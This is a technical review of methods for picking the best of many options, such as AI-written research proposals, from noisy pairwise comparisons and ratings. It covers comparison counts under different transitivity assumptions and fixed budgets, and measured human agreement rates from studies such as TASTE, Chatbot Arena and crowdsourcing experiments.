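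The same 2017 paper proved that ranking all the options can take order k² comparisons under strong transitivity, because one important pair may be hidden among all the others. Suppose the first option always beats the last, while every other pair is almost exactly a coin flip. An acceptable ranking only has to put the first option above the last. Someone who never compares those two gets their order right half the time. Someone who tries a tenth of all the pairs has a 10% chance of including the right one, so they succeed about 55% of the time. The hidden pair doesn't make an ε-best option harder to find, since every option except the last qualifies.

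### Where it becomes quadratic

With only weak transitivity, finding the best of k options also takes at least order k² comparisons, as Falahatgar, Jain and colleagues (2018) proved in *The Limits of Maxing, Ranking, and Preference Learning*. Under moderate transitivity, they found a method that needs a number of comparisons proportional to k.

A chain of 1,024 proposals illustrates the difference. Each proposal beats the one directly below it 75% of the time, and beats each one further down only 50.001% of the time. The top proposal is the only one that never loses clearly. To find it, a person has to look for clear results, which only 1,023 of the 523,776 pairs have, and would try about 512 pairs on average before finding the first. Each clear result joins two pieces of the chain, but while several pieces remain, the top of any of them could be the top of the whole chain, so the person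 needs nearly all the clear results. With k proposals, there are k − 1 clear results, and finding each one takes a number of pairs proportional to k on average, so the total number of pairs grows as k².

Moderate transitivity rules this chain out. If the first proposal beats the second 75% of the time and the second beats the third 75% of the time, the first must beat the third at least 75% of the time, so clear results can't be limited to a few pairs.

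The example depends on the 2017 paper's definition of ε-best, under which no option may beat the chosen one by more than ε. In the chain, the third proposal fails this test because it loses clearly to the second, although the true best beats it only slightly. Under strong transitivity, it would be enough to compare an option with the best, because no other option beats it by a larger margin.

The quadratic count also depends on allowing arbitrarily small margins. If the better option in every pair wins at least 60% of the time, Feige and colleagues' tournament works for any consistent order, and the number of comparisons stays proportional to k.

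### Finding and checking a Condorcet winner

A Condorcet winner can exist even if the other options form cycles. With error-free answers, it never loses a match, so it wins any knockout, which takes k − 1 comparisons for k options. Comparing the knockout's winner with every option it hasn't met shows whether it is a Condorcet winner. With 16 options, the knockout's winner has already met four opponents, so the check adds 11 comparisons, for a total of 26. With 1,024 options, the total is 2,036. If the knockout's winner loses any comparison in the check, no Condorcet winner exists.

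When answers are noisy, each match needs repeated comparisons. If each answer has a 25% chance of being wrong, continuing each of the 11 extra matches until one option leads by four answers takes about 86 comparisons in total on average. A true Condorcet winner still has about a 13% chance of wrongly losing at least one of these matches.

Small margins add many more answers to the total. If the winner beats a rival only 50.5% of the time, that match alone takes about 60,000 answers by the Hoeffding formula at δ = 0.05. But the match doesn't have to be settled if another option clearly beats the rival.

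### Ruling out rivals through other opponents

Saad and colleagues trace this idea to a 2016 method by Karnin, which looks for the opponent that beats each rival most heavily and then verifies those losses. For fixed k and very small δ, its average number of comparisons is within a constant factor of the minimum. But the search covers all pairs, which adds a term that grows with k² and dominates when there are many options. The 2024 procedure by Maiti and colleagues avoids this search, but its count, the sum over rivals, is very high when the winner is nearly tied with many of them.

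Saad and colleagues' own procedure can use either route. Suppose s of the k options beat a particular rival by a margin of at least Δ. A random opponent is one of them with probability s/k, so the search goes through about k/s opponents, with order 1/Δ² comparisons for each. Once the search has found a suitable opponent, certifying the loss takes order ln(1/δ)/Δ² more. For one rival, then, the two parts are roughly

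search: k/(sΔ²)  certification: ln(1/δ)/Δ².

Looking for a heavier defeat makes certification cheaper, but fewer opponents can provide one, so the search may take longer. (The search for the hardest rival also needs a factor of ln(1/δ), which adds little in the example below.)

Suppose there are 100 proposals. One is solid in every respect and beats each of the others 52% of the time. The other 99 are specialists arranged in a circle. Each beats the next 49 around the circle 75% of the time and loses to the remaining 49 at the same rate. With δ = 0.05, ruling out the specialists by comparing each with the winner takes about 741,000 comparisons, by the sum over rivals. But each specialist also loses to 49 other specialists by a margin of 0.25. Finding one of those 49 takes about 33 comparisons and certifying the loss takes about 48 more, so ruling out all 99 specialists this way takes roughly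 8,000, about one ninetieth as many.

When few opponents clearly beat a rival, comparing the rival directly with the winner can take fewer comparisons than searching for one of those opponents. Suppose there are 1,024 proposals, the winner beats each rival 52% of the time, and each rival has only one opponent that clearly beats it. Searching for that opponent would take about 16,400 comparisons per rival, while comparing the rival with the winner would take about 7,500.

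In each round, the procedure gives every remaining option a two-part score, then drops the lowest-scoring eighth. For the first part, it searches all k options for a strong opponent and estimates how badly the option loses to it. The second part estimates one of the option's weaker results against the other remaining options. This part matters when the true winner is almost tied with another option, because the first part is then close to zero and barely separates the winner from the others. If the final results aren't clear enough to certify the winner, the procedure doubles its budget and starts again.

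Any procedure that doesn't know in advance which opponents clearly beat each rival has to search for them. Saad and colleagues proved this by shuffling the sizes of each rival's losses among the opponents that beat it. The shuffling never changes which option in a pair is better, so the lower limit on comparisons also applies when the options have a consistent order.

The 8,000 in the example leaves out large constants and logarithmic factors. The proven limit on the number of comparisons the procedure needs includes a logarithm raised to the sixth power. With 100 options, the published procedure makes no comparisons unless its budget is at least about 27,600. In their simulations, Saad and colleagues adjusted each method by a fixed factor to compensate for such conservative constants. With 64 options, their procedure needed fewer comparisons than the one by Maiti and colleagues, and Karnin's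 became competitive when the clear margins were large. As the number of options rose from 100 to 900, the number of comparisons needed grew much faster for Karnin's method than for theirs.

### When no option beats all the others

Without the solid proposal, the 99 specialists have no Condorcet winner, because each loses to 49 others. The person then needs another definition of "best". The Borda winner is the option with the highest chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. The Copeland winner is the option that has a better than even chance against the largest number of opponents. Both always exist, though several options can tie.

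A Condorcet winner is always the Copeland winner, but it needn't be the Borda winner. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B always beats C. A is the Condorcet winner, but B is the Borda winner because its chance of beating a random opponent is 74.5%, compared with 51% for A. The Borda winner also depends on which other options are included. Adding near-copies of C would raise B's Borda score without making B any better.

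Finding a Borda winner takes relatively few comparisons because each comparison with a random opponent acts as a yes/no score for one option, so options can be scored individually. Falahatgar and colleagues (2017) used this to find an option whose Borda score is within ε of the highest with order k log(1/δ)/ε² comparisons, without assuming transitivity. A simple version compares every option with 2 ln(2k/δ)/ε² random opponents. For 16 proposals with ε = δ = 0.05, it takes about 82,700 comparisons and also gives an approximate Borda ranking.

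Finding the exact Copeland winner can require checking almost every pair. With an error-free judge, each of the 99 specialists beats exactly 49 others. Reversing a single result gives one specialist 50 wins and makes it the only Copeland winner. The reversed result could be in any of the 4,851 pairs, so the person has to check nearly all of them. The exact Borda winner is equally hard to find, because with an error-free judge the Borda score is the share of opponents an option beats. The Borda goal takes fewer comparisons if the person accepts a small loss in score, since one extra win changes the score by only about 0.01, well within a tolerance of 0.05.

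Noise makes near ties anywhere in the field a problem for the Copeland winner. Saad and colleagues report that, when a Condorcet winner exists, a known method for finding the Copeland winner takes order

ln(1/δ) × the largest value, over all options i, of the sum of 1/Δ² over i's pairs.

If two weak options are separated by a margin of 0.001, that pair adds about three million comparisons at δ = 0.05, even though neither option can be the overall winner.

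### Testing whether an order exists

A person could check for a consistent order before relying on one. Most statistical tests assume transitivity unless the data contradict it, so a test that finds no violation may simply have too little data. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that weak transitivity fails. The test measures how far the results for each triple of options are from a cycle in either direction. If even the closest triple is far enough from a cycle, the person can conclude that an order exists. For a 5% chance of a false conclusion, the required distance is the same for any number of options, provided that the person compares each pair often enough.

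The test needs the same number of comparisons for every pair. In simulations with up to 15 options, Toyoda used 100 to 900 per pair, or 10,500 to 94,500 in total for 15 options. At 100 per pair, 16 proposals would take 12,000 comparisons, and 1,024 would take more than 52 million. The adaptive bracket for 16 proposals with an error rate of 0.25 took 117 on average. Someone choosing only one proposal can instead check it against its rivals, because cycles among proposals that all lose to it don't affect the choice.

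## What ratings, longer lists and small fixed budgets change

So far, the person has compared two options at a time until the result was reliable enough. Many people can't work this way. A panel may have agreed to make only 200 judgements, and its members might rather give a quick thumbs-up than compare two long proposals. Asking other kinds of questions, and choosing them better, can yield more information from a small number of judgements.

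### Doing the best with a fixed number of judgements

Most of the procedures in earlier sections take a failure probability δ and run until they reach it. Researchers call this the fixed-confidence setting. In the fixed-budget setting, the person has R judgements and wants the smallest chance of failure, or the smallest expected loss of quality, when those run out.

Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, point out that running a fixed-confidence procedure until the budget runs out may not be the best way to use a fixed number of judgements. Suppose a person has 60 comparisons for 16 proposals and an error rate of 0.25. The bracket that continues each match until one proposal leads by four takes 117 comparisons on average, about 62 of them in the first round. The person would run out with about eight proposals left, and picking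 one of those at random would find the best about 12% of the time.

If every match runs until one option leads by two, the whole bracket takes 48 comparisons on average and finds the best option 66% of the time, but about one session in 18 needs more than 60. If 60 is a strict limit, using 3, 3, 7 and 9 comparisons per match in the four rounds takes 59 in total and finds the best option 63% of the time.

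Goldberger and Rudi note that fixed-confidence procedures tend to need far more judgements than a small panel can supply. These procedures' guarantees have to hold for every set of options the assumptions allow, including sets with near ties, and the proofs leave a wide safety margin. The Knockout algorithm's limit for 16 proposals was 574,000 comparisons.

With only a few judgements per option, simulations are more informative than proofs, because guarantees for fixed budgets can also be loose. Saha and Gopalan analyse a method that, when options are compared in pairs, amounts to a knockout tournament with the same number of answers in every match. For 16 proposals where the best beats each rival 75% of the time, their formula reaches a 5% failure probability only after about 5,400 comparisons (taking its unstated constant as one). The exact calculation for such a knockout gives 255.

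Laureti, Mathiesen and Zhang, in *Selection by pairwise comparisons with limited resources*, simulated a hard case in which the best of k options beats each of the others 60% of the time and the others are all evenly matched. They counted the comparisons needed for a 60% chance of finding the best. With repeated round-robins, the count grew as k^1.5, so 100 times as many options would take 1,000 times as many comparisons. When they instead chose each pair to most reduce the uncertainty about which option is best, the count grew only in proportion to k, but this method requires knowing the win probabilities in advance.

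Full sorting is also a poor use of a small budget. *Active Learners as Efficient PRP Rerankers* (2026) tested language models that compare search results two at a time. Methods that chose the pairs adaptively gave better top-ten lists on small budgets, and sorting helped mainly on large ones. Asking about each pair once, in a random order, also worked better than asking in both orders, which covers only about half as many pairs on the same budget.

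### Rating first and comparing later

Goldberger and Rudi simulated evaluators who could either rate a single option, by saying whether it deserved a thumbs-up, or compare two options and say which was better. The goal was to select the best option or the best few, up to a tenth of the total, from 10, 20, 40, 80 or 160 options. A rating used one unit of the budget and was right 75% of the time. A comparison used two or three units and was right 85% of the time. The budget was four units per option, so 40 options allowed 160 ratings, 80 two-unit comparisons or 53 three-unit comparisons.

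The 85% is an average over random pairs. It roughly matches the earlier judge whose noise was half the spread of quality, and who picked the best of 100 options over the runner-up only 69% of the time.

A thumbs-up in this model means the option seems better than average, so ratings help remove weak options but are bad at finding the best one. If the panel spent the whole budget on four ratings per option, about a fifth of the options would get four thumbs-up (8 out of 40, or 32 out of 160), and the panel would have no basis for ranking them. The best of 100 options gets a thumbs-up 99.4% of the time and the runner-up 98.4%. Telling those two apart with 95% reliability takes either roughly 600 ratings of each or 17 direct comparisons.

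It therefore makes sense to start with ratings and finish with comparisons. Rating each of 40 options twice uses 80 units, half the budget. About 13 options get two thumbs-up, and the best is among them 95% of the time. A knockout among 13 options has 12 matches, so the other 80 units cover about two answers per match if each answer uses 3 units, or three if each uses 2.

Goldberger and Rudi's method chooses each question based on the earlier answers. It keeps an estimate of each option's quality and sets a cutoff so that, on average, the right number of options lie above it. It then picks the question that most reduces, per unit of cost, the expected loss from options on the wrong side of the cutoff.

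Near the end, the method switches to a simpler rule that picks the question with the largest immediate benefit. That rule does badly on its own because often no single answer can change which options are ahead, so every question has zero immediate benefit.

The method also rated first and compared later, although nothing in it requires that order. When it had to select two of 40 options and each comparison used 3 units of the budget, it spent the first half of the budget mostly on ratings, at first spread almost evenly and then concentrated on the stronger options. In the second half, it gradually shifted to comparisons, mainly between options close to the cutoff.

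Ratings alone lost 1.34 to 15.9 times as much quality as this mixture. Comparisons alone did about as well as the mixture when each comparison used two units of the budget. Raising this to three units increased the quality lost by 57% to 167% for comparisons alone, but by 43% to 88% for the mixture, which could replace some comparisons with ratings. Ratings are therefore more useful when each comparison uses more of the budget.

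A fixed plan that used ratings for the first half of the budget and comparisons for the second came close to the full method. It lost up to 29% more quality than the full method in 22 of the 24 settings, and slightly less in the other two, where the difference was within the statistical error. The software still chose which options to rate and compare, so a person following the plan by hand would probably do somewhat worse.

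A panel usually gets its questions in batches, which makes the method less adaptive. Compared with asking one question at a time, splitting the budget into 32 rounds raised the loss by 5% to 8%, and splitting it into four rounds raised the loss by 31% to 145%.

The method also requires an assumption about how accurate the evaluators are. When their true accuracies were 65% for ratings and 75% for comparisons, assuming 75% and 85% gave a loss 3% to 9% lower than using the true figures, so the method isn't optimal even with correct information. Underestimating evaluators whose true accuracies were 85% and 90% raised the loss by 5% for 20 options, 41% for 80 and 74% for 160. Good options quickly collected several thumbs-up, so the method placed too much confidence in them and began comparing them before it had rated enough of the others.

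All of these results come from simulations with independent errors. If one person gives all the ratings and makes persistent errors, ratings will be less useful than they were here. Such errors should affect comparisons less, because each comparison can involve a new opponent.

Ratings can also fail because too many options get the same score. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two language models judged descriptions of spacecraft landings, and both were more accurate at comparing descriptions than at scoring them. The stronger model was better than the weaker one at comparing but worse at scoring. It gave so many scores of 0 or 9 that it tied half of the pairs it should have separated.

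### Showing more than two options at once

A person can also judge several options together. *Human-powered Sorts and Joins* (2011) describes a task in which crowd workers rank up to seven squares by size. Ranking all seven gives the results of 21 pairwise comparisons in one answer.

The usual model for such answers is Plackett–Luce. Each option has a positive weight, and the person picks it from a list with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight of the list. If the best proposal has weight 3 and the others have weight 1, it beats any other proposal 75% of the time. The person picks it from a list of four 50% of the time and from a list of 16 about 17% of the time.

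Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, proved that if the person names only the winner of each list, finding an ε-best option takes at least of order k ln(1/δ)/ε² answers in the worst case. This is the same order as for pairs, however long the lists are.

When a person picks the best option from a longer list, each answer covers more options, but the winner is less likely to be one of any particular two. If 16 proposals are about equally good, one of two particular proposals wins only 2 times in 16, so the person has to judge the list about eight times to get one answer that ranks one of those two above the other. With eight answers, they could instead have judged eight separate pairs, which also cover all 16 proposals.

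Saha and Gopalan showed in 2019 that when the best option is far ahead, showing people longer lists can cut the number of answers needed by a factor of up to the length of the list. For example, if the best of 16 proposals has weight 1 and the others each have weight 0.01, a person who sees all 16 together names the best one 87% of the time. This takes one answer, while a knockout between pairs would take 15.

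Having the person rank the top few options in each list, instead of naming only the winner, reduces the number of answers needed even in the worst case. If the person ranks the top r options, the lower limit on that number falls to order k ln(1/δ)/(rε²), and Saha and Gopalan gave procedures that match it up to logarithmic factors. Fewer answers are needed because each one settles more pairs. Ranking the top three of 16 options settles 15 + 14 + 13 = 42 pairs, while naming the winner settles 15.

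In these counts, a list of 16 is one answer, just like a pair, although it takes much longer to read. The table uses their simplest procedure, which repeatedly shows the winner so far alongside new proposals. The figures are for 16 proposals with ε = δ = 0.05, and "proposals read" is the number of answers times the length of the list.

| Options shown at once | Person's answer | Answers | Proposals read |
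|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Winner | 155,000 | 310,000 |
| 4 | Winner | 103,000 | 414,000 |
| 4 | Top three in order | 34,000 | 138,000 |
| 16 | Winner | 83,000 | 1,323,000 |
| 16 | Top three in order | 28,000 | 441,000 |

The totals are worst-case limits that nobody would use in practice, but their ratios are informative. Naming one winner out of four takes a third fewer answers than judging pairs, but a third more reading. Ranking all four reduces both. For long proposals, ranking short lists completely therefore seems better than picking winners from long ones, provided that people choose second and third place as carefully as first (in a list of four, the top three determine the fourth).

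The Plackett–Luce model also assumes that adding an option to a list doesn't change the odds between the others. This is doubtful for AI-written proposals because some may be near copies. Suppose a reader likes A and B equally, and the list also contains a copy of B. The model gives each a one-third chance of being chosen, but a real reader might choose A half the time and split the other half between B and its copy. A would then win twice as often as B and look better, even though the reader likes them equally.

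### Timing the answers

How long a person takes to answer is extra information that costs them no effort. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a standard psychological model in which evidence for one option or the other builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold. Strong preferences reach the threshold sooner. In this model, the average decision time depends on how reliable the choice is:

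| Better option wins | Average decision time, compared with a tie |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 99% |
| 75% | 91% |
| 95% | 61% |
| 99% | 43% |
| 99.9% | 29% |

A few dozen choices can't distinguish a 99% preference from a 99.9% one, because the same option wins nearly every time, but the decision times differ by about a third. For preferences of 50% and 60%, the times are almost identical, so timing adds almost no information about near ties.

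The paper estimates the strength of a preference by dividing the average choice (+1 for one option, −1 for the other) by the average decision time. It tests this in simulated searches with a fixed total time, based on participants' behaviour in three earlier experiments. Adding decision times consistently reduced the chance of picking a wrong option, compared with using the same method on choices alone.

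The searches relied on options having known features, with a person's liking for an option equal to a weighted sum of those features. A fast, obvious choice between two options then also gives information about others that share their features. Without such features, most of the difficulty is in separating the best option from its closest rivals, where response times help least. The model also assumes that a person takes the same time to read every pair, which is clearly false for proposals of different lengths.

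### Letting an AI system choose the questions

Software can schedule comparisons for people to judge. *Automatic design optimization of preference-based subjective evaluation with online learning* (2024) uses merge sort to choose which pairs crowd workers judge, and a statistical test to decide when they have judged a pair often enough.

*Surprise-Guided MergeSort* (Park, Chung and Jang, 2026) uses an AI model, Qwen-3.5, to predict which comparisons need a human. The model first scores every item, and merge sort starts from the resulting order. Each pair that merge sort needs to compare then gets a "surprise" score, which is high if the model is unsure about the pair, if its five simulated votes disagree, or if the two items have similar ratings from the human answers so far. The most surprising pairs go to the human. The software fills in some of the others from the current ratings or the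 existing order, and skips pairs whose results follow from earlier answers by transitivity.

Park and colleagues tested the method on three sets of images, ranked by quality, and three sets of texts, ranked by similarity. They had a budget of 600 human comparisons and used 100 of them to check how often the AI model agreed with the human. The software inferred up to 535 more comparisons.

They measured success with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Multiplied by 100, τ averaged 71.1 for their method, so about 86% of pairs were in the right order. Active Elo, a method that compares items with similar ratings, averaged 64.1, or 82% of pairs. The gap looks less impressive given that choosing pairs at random scored 66.8 and the best rival method scored 68.1.

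The advantage depended on how well the AI model judged the material. If the model agrees with the human on fewer than 70% of the test comparisons, the method drops merge sort and infers nothing. This happened on one set of artificially distorted images. On one of the text sets, agreement was high enough to keep merge sort, but random pairs still did slightly better (63.9 against 63.5).

Park and colleagues ran each test only once, and they simulated the human too, as a true score plus random noise. They aimed for a full ranking, so their results don't show how well the method would find a single best option. They also didn't measure how many of the inferred results were right. Accuracy matters more in a knockout, where one wrong inference can eliminate the best option, than in a full ranking, where a few mistakes among 535 would have little effect.

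## How often people err in comparisons and how long they take

Most of the counts so far assume an error rate of 0.25, which was chosen for convenience rather than measured, and none includes the time a person takes. Very few studies have measured error rates or times for the judgement at issue here, in which a knowledgeable person reads two proposals and says which is better. One study from 2026 comes close, and the rest of the evidence is about chatbot answers, car prices, search results and school essays.

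### Researchers judging AI-written proposals

In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field judged 135 research proposals written by the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. The proposals were about 280 words long and came in 45 sets of three, with all three proposals in a set answering the same question. Four researchers judged each set. They first worked alone, giving each proposal an overall score from 1 to 5 and rating their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. Then they discussed the set in pairs and revised their scores.

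A higher score counts as a preference, so each researcher makes three comparisons per set. Baig and colleagues checked each researcher's preferences against those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair, who hadn't discussed the proposals with that researcher.

Before the discussions, the researchers agreed in 53% of the 328 comparisons in which both sides had a preference. This is hardly distinguishable from chance. Pairs of coin tosses would agree 50% of the time on average, and 328 pairs would agree between 45% and 55% of the time in 95 cases out of 100. The real uncertainty is larger, because the same people and proposals appear in many of the comparisons. After the discussions, overall agreement was 49%.

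Agreement was clearly above chance only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. Other researchers shared 68% of these. For the other combinations of confidence level and stage of the process, agreement ranged from 42% to 59%. The 68% comes from 58 comparisons, about a fifth of those made after discussion, so its standard error is about 6 percentage points. One researcher made 30 of the 58, and three of the ten researchers made none of them.

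For their benchmark for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores ranked the two proposals in the same order 77% of the time (85 pairs, excluding ties). Because some proposals appeared in many pairs, Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten, and the agreement rate ranged from 70% to 82% depending on how they chose which pairs to drop. The best AI model scored 60% on the benchmark.

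The 77% is too optimistic for someone looking for the best proposal, because the selection excludes the close pairs that make the search hard. A large difference in score alone wasn't enough for high agreement. When researchers scored two proposals from the same set at least two points apart but weren't strongly confident after discussion, agreement stayed between 45% and 53%.

But the 53% figure may be too pessimistic for a first pass through unsorted proposals. The AI model wrote 80 proposals for each question, and AI graders cut these to three before any researcher saw them. If the graders had any skill, they removed many of the weak proposals that a person could easily have rejected. TASTE's sets of three probably resemble the last few matches of a search more than the first ones.

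### From agreement to accuracy

Two judges can agree because both are right or because both are wrong. If each is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

A = a² + (1 − a)².

Solving for a gives a = ½ + ½√(2A − 1), taking the solution above one half. An agreement rate of 68% therefore implies that each judge is right 80% of the time, and a rate of 53% implies 62%.

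| Judgements | Agreement | Implied accuracy | Range from sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 62% | 50–70% |
| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% | 80% | 67–89% |
| Benchmark pairs | 77% | 87% | 80–93% |

The ranges are calculated as if the comparisons were independent, so the true ranges are wider. The equation has no solution for 49% agreement, because independent judges with the same accuracy can't agree less than half the time except by chance.

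With δ = 0.05, the sharp formula gives about 25 comparisons per option for an accuracy of 62% and 3.6 for 80%. A majority vote of about 11 independent judges who are each right 62% of the time would be as accurate as one judge who is right 80% of the time.

The conversion relies on several assumptions, and most of the likely violations make judges look more accurate than they are. The most serious is shared error. Two of the earlier judges with partly shared errors are each right 75% of the time and would agree 75% of the time, but the equation would put their accuracy at 85%.

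Pairs that differ in difficulty also inflate the result. In the earlier bell-curve model, with noise as large as the spread of quality, two judges agree on 66.7% of random pairs and each is right on 75%. That agreement rate is close to the 68% for confident judgements, so the earlier figures for 10 and 100 proposals may roughly describe a confident expert, since they assumed the same amount of noise. An agreement rate of 53% would require noise about three times the spread of quality. The best of 100 proposals would then beat the runner-up only about 53% of the time, and separating the two would take more than nine times as many comparisons as before.

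The two judges may also differ in accuracy, since the 68% compares a confident researcher with others who could have any level of confidence. With margins Δ₁ and Δ₂, the agreement rate is ½ + 2Δ₁Δ₂, so a rate of 68% implies only that the product of the margins is 0.09. Both could be right 80% of the time, or the confident one 95% of the time and the other 70%. The other judge must be right at least 68% of the time on these pairs, because that is the accuracy needed for 68% agreement even if the confident one is always right. So if the equation holds, the pairs that inspired confidence were easier for everyone.

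Finally, the equation assumes that one proposal is better for both judges. An AI model sorted 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
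| One researcher didn't know relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answers the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Someone choosing a proposal for their own project isn't making a mistake if they weight novelty more heavily than a colleague does. If we therefore remove 21% of the disagreements, the first-round agreement rate rises from 53% to about 59%, and the implied accuracy from 62% to 71%. This adjustment is rough, because the classified disagreements were between discussion partners, while the 53% doesn't measure agreement between partners. A better measure would be how often people contradict their own considered judgement, which TASTE doesn't report.

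Almost a third of the disagreements come from misreading, confusing text or ignorance of earlier work. Careful rereading or a literature search could presumably resolve many of these, but disagreements about what an experiment would show may last until someone runs it.

### Margins between AI models

Much more data exists on how people compare AI models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Among the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, the stronger model won a median of 82% of the votes, a margin of 0.32 above an even split. Six of the 34 pairs (17.6%) had margins of 0.10 or less. That share was 14.2% in a collection of image comparisons and 41% on a site where users compare code they can run.

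Lee calculates that it takes about 2.63/Δ² votes to have a 90% chance of detecting a margin of Δ at the 5% significance level. The six close pairs had a median margin of 0.072, which would take about 500 votes to detect.

At a margin of 0.10, the formula gives 263 votes, while the earlier table gives 67 answers for a majority that is right 95% of the time. The formula's number is larger because a significance test has to show that the models aren't equal. Its 2.63 is (1.96 + 1.28)²/4, where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 1.28 from the 90% chance of detection. Someone who has to pick one of the two anyway only needs the majority to favor the better one, which takes about 1.64²/4, or 0.68, divided by Δ². The person choosing a proposal is in this position and needs only about a quarter of Lee's number.

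These margins can't serve as error rates for judging proposals, because each vote in Chatbot Arena is usually about a different prompt. If one model gives the better answer to 57% of prompts and every voter recognizes the better answer, the margin is 0.07 even though nobody has made a mistake. Lee found that results do vary from prompt to prompt, about 1.5 times as much on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench, a fixed set of test questions, for pairs of models that people had compared on both. The margins are therefore more useful for deciding which of two AI systems should write the proposals.

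Lee's analysis of correlated votes applies more directly to proposals. If any two votes have correlation ρ, then n votes are worth only

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. At a margin of 0.05, the test needs 1,051 independent votes. A correlation of just 0.001 caps the total at 1,000, so no number of votes is enough. Lee found almost no correlation in the Chatbot Arena data, where users rarely repeat a prompt. People who all read the same two proposals would probably have much more in common. With a correlation of 0.05, for example, even an unlimited panel would be worth only 20 independent judges.

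Lee suggests estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes before deciding how many to collect. Such a pilot can identify an easy comparison but gives little information about a close one. In Lee's example, one model wins 56% of 50 votes, which implies that about 730 votes are needed. The standard error of that 56% is 7 percentage points, so the true margin could easily be 0.20, which would take 66 votes to detect, or zero, which no number of votes would detect.

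### Crowds looking for the best of 50 items

*The Importance of Being Expert* (Anagnostopoulos, Becchetti and colleagues, 2015) reports complete searches in which paid workers on the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower looked for the most expensive car and the picture with the fewest dots. The researchers first gave each of many pairs to at least 21 workers and took the majority answer. For the dots, the majority was nearly always right once enough people had answered, even if the numbers of dots were within 10% of each other. For cars whose prices differed by up to 20%, the majority's accuracy levelled off at 60% to 70% as more workers answered.

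The levelling off suggests that workers shared errors, which the crowd data from Addanki and colleagues couldn't distinguish from guessing. Most workers probably had the same wrong idea about certain cars. Answers for some pairs may still have been close to random, but 21 answers are too few to tell.

Anagnostopoulos and colleagues then had workers search for the best of 50 items, using the elimination method from Ajtai and colleagues:

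| Task | Searches that found the best of 50 |
|---|---|
| Picture with the fewest dots | 13 of 14 |
| Most expensive car | 0 of 14 |
| Best search result for a technical query | 1 of 4 |

In the car searches, the workers usually ended up with the fourth most expensive car, and sometimes with one outside the top ten. Few people choosing among 50 proposals would mind getting the fourth best, so the zero makes the experiment look more discouraging than it is.

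The workers were much better at producing a shortlist. In a second design, they compared all pairs within small groups and discarded any item that lost too often, until at most nine remained. The most expensive car made the shortlist in both runs with the cars, although some much cheaper cars did too. But taking the majority vote of seven workers on each of the remaining comparisons didn't identify the most expensive car.

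The technical queries asked for the best known methods for two problems in theoretical computer science. In every run of the second design, the best result made the shortlist, and researchers in the field then picked it. Two queries provide little evidence, but the results fit the idea that people without special knowledge can reject weak options and still be unable to choose among the strong ones.

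Venetis, Garcia-Molina and colleagues (2012), in *Max algorithms in crowdsourcing environments*, had studied the same problem without experts. As Anagnostopoulos and colleagues describe it, their approach takes a budget and a model of the workers' errors and uses a computer search to find the best settings for a tournament. The settings can only be as good as the error model. A model with independent errors would suit the dots, but for the cars it would lead to paying for repeated comparisons that don't help.

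### Ten thousand judgements of search results

A larger experiment treated the search for the best answer to a question as a dueling-bandit problem. In *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits*, Yan, Luo and colleagues say that, in practice, a procedure that uses human judges must handle ties and must not ask about the same pair too often, because each repeat needs a new person.

*Offline Evaluation via Human Preference Judgments* (Yan, 2022) used 50 questions, each with 5 to 130 short passages that might answer it. Its procedure compares every passage with seven others chosen at random and drops those that win fewer than half of their comparisons. It repeats this until nine or fewer are left, then compares all the remaining pairs. Crowd workers made 10,697 usable judgements, including a second round of final comparisons. They averaged about 214 judgements per question and 7 per passage, and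 each judgement cost just under 36 cents.

Seven judgements per passage is close to the 7.3 per option that the bracket of 16 took at an error rate of 0.25. But the finals often gave different results when different workers repeated them. The two rounds had a best passage in common for only 22 of the 50 questions, even though ties meant that each round named an average of 1.5 best passages per question. Picking that many at random from nine finalists would produce a match for about a quarter of the questions, and for more if there were fewer finalists. The rounds may have differed because the finalists were about equally good, since the procedure had already removed the weaker passages.

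Some passages turned out to be exact copies of others, which nobody had noticed beforehand, and these copies provided a better test. An exact copy of the winning passage should do as well as the winner, apart from luck. For ten questions where the procedure had to eliminate passages before the final, the winners had 12 copies in total. Nine reached the top five, two fell out in the elimination rounds, and one made it only into the upper half. So a passage as good as the eventual winner missed the top five about a quarter of the time, though with only 12 copies the true rate could be much higher or lower.

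Yan excluded workers who failed more than a quarter of the test questions, which paired a known good answer with an irrelevant passage. Yan took the simulations' error rate of 0.25 from this cutoff, not from measured errors on real pairs.

The simulations used 100 strictly ordered options and a limit of 1,000 comparisons. A knockout with ten answers per match found the best option in 71.5% of runs, matching the exact calculation. The procedure Yan used with real workers found it in about half of the runs, using 599 to 781 comparisons. Most of the bandit algorithms did much worse because they were designed for far more comparisons.

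By the earlier formulas, a bracket in which each match continues until one option leads by four would beat all of these. It would find the best of 100 options about 92% of the time, with about 770 comparisons on average. But a single close match could need more than 20 different people, which conflicts with the requirement to limit repeats.

### Comparisons per essay

Schools and education researchers use a method called comparative judgement to mark work that is hard to score. *Comparative judgement in education research* describes a typical case, in which English teachers see two pieces of writing at a time and choose the better one. A statistical model then combines several teachers' decisions into a score for each piece.

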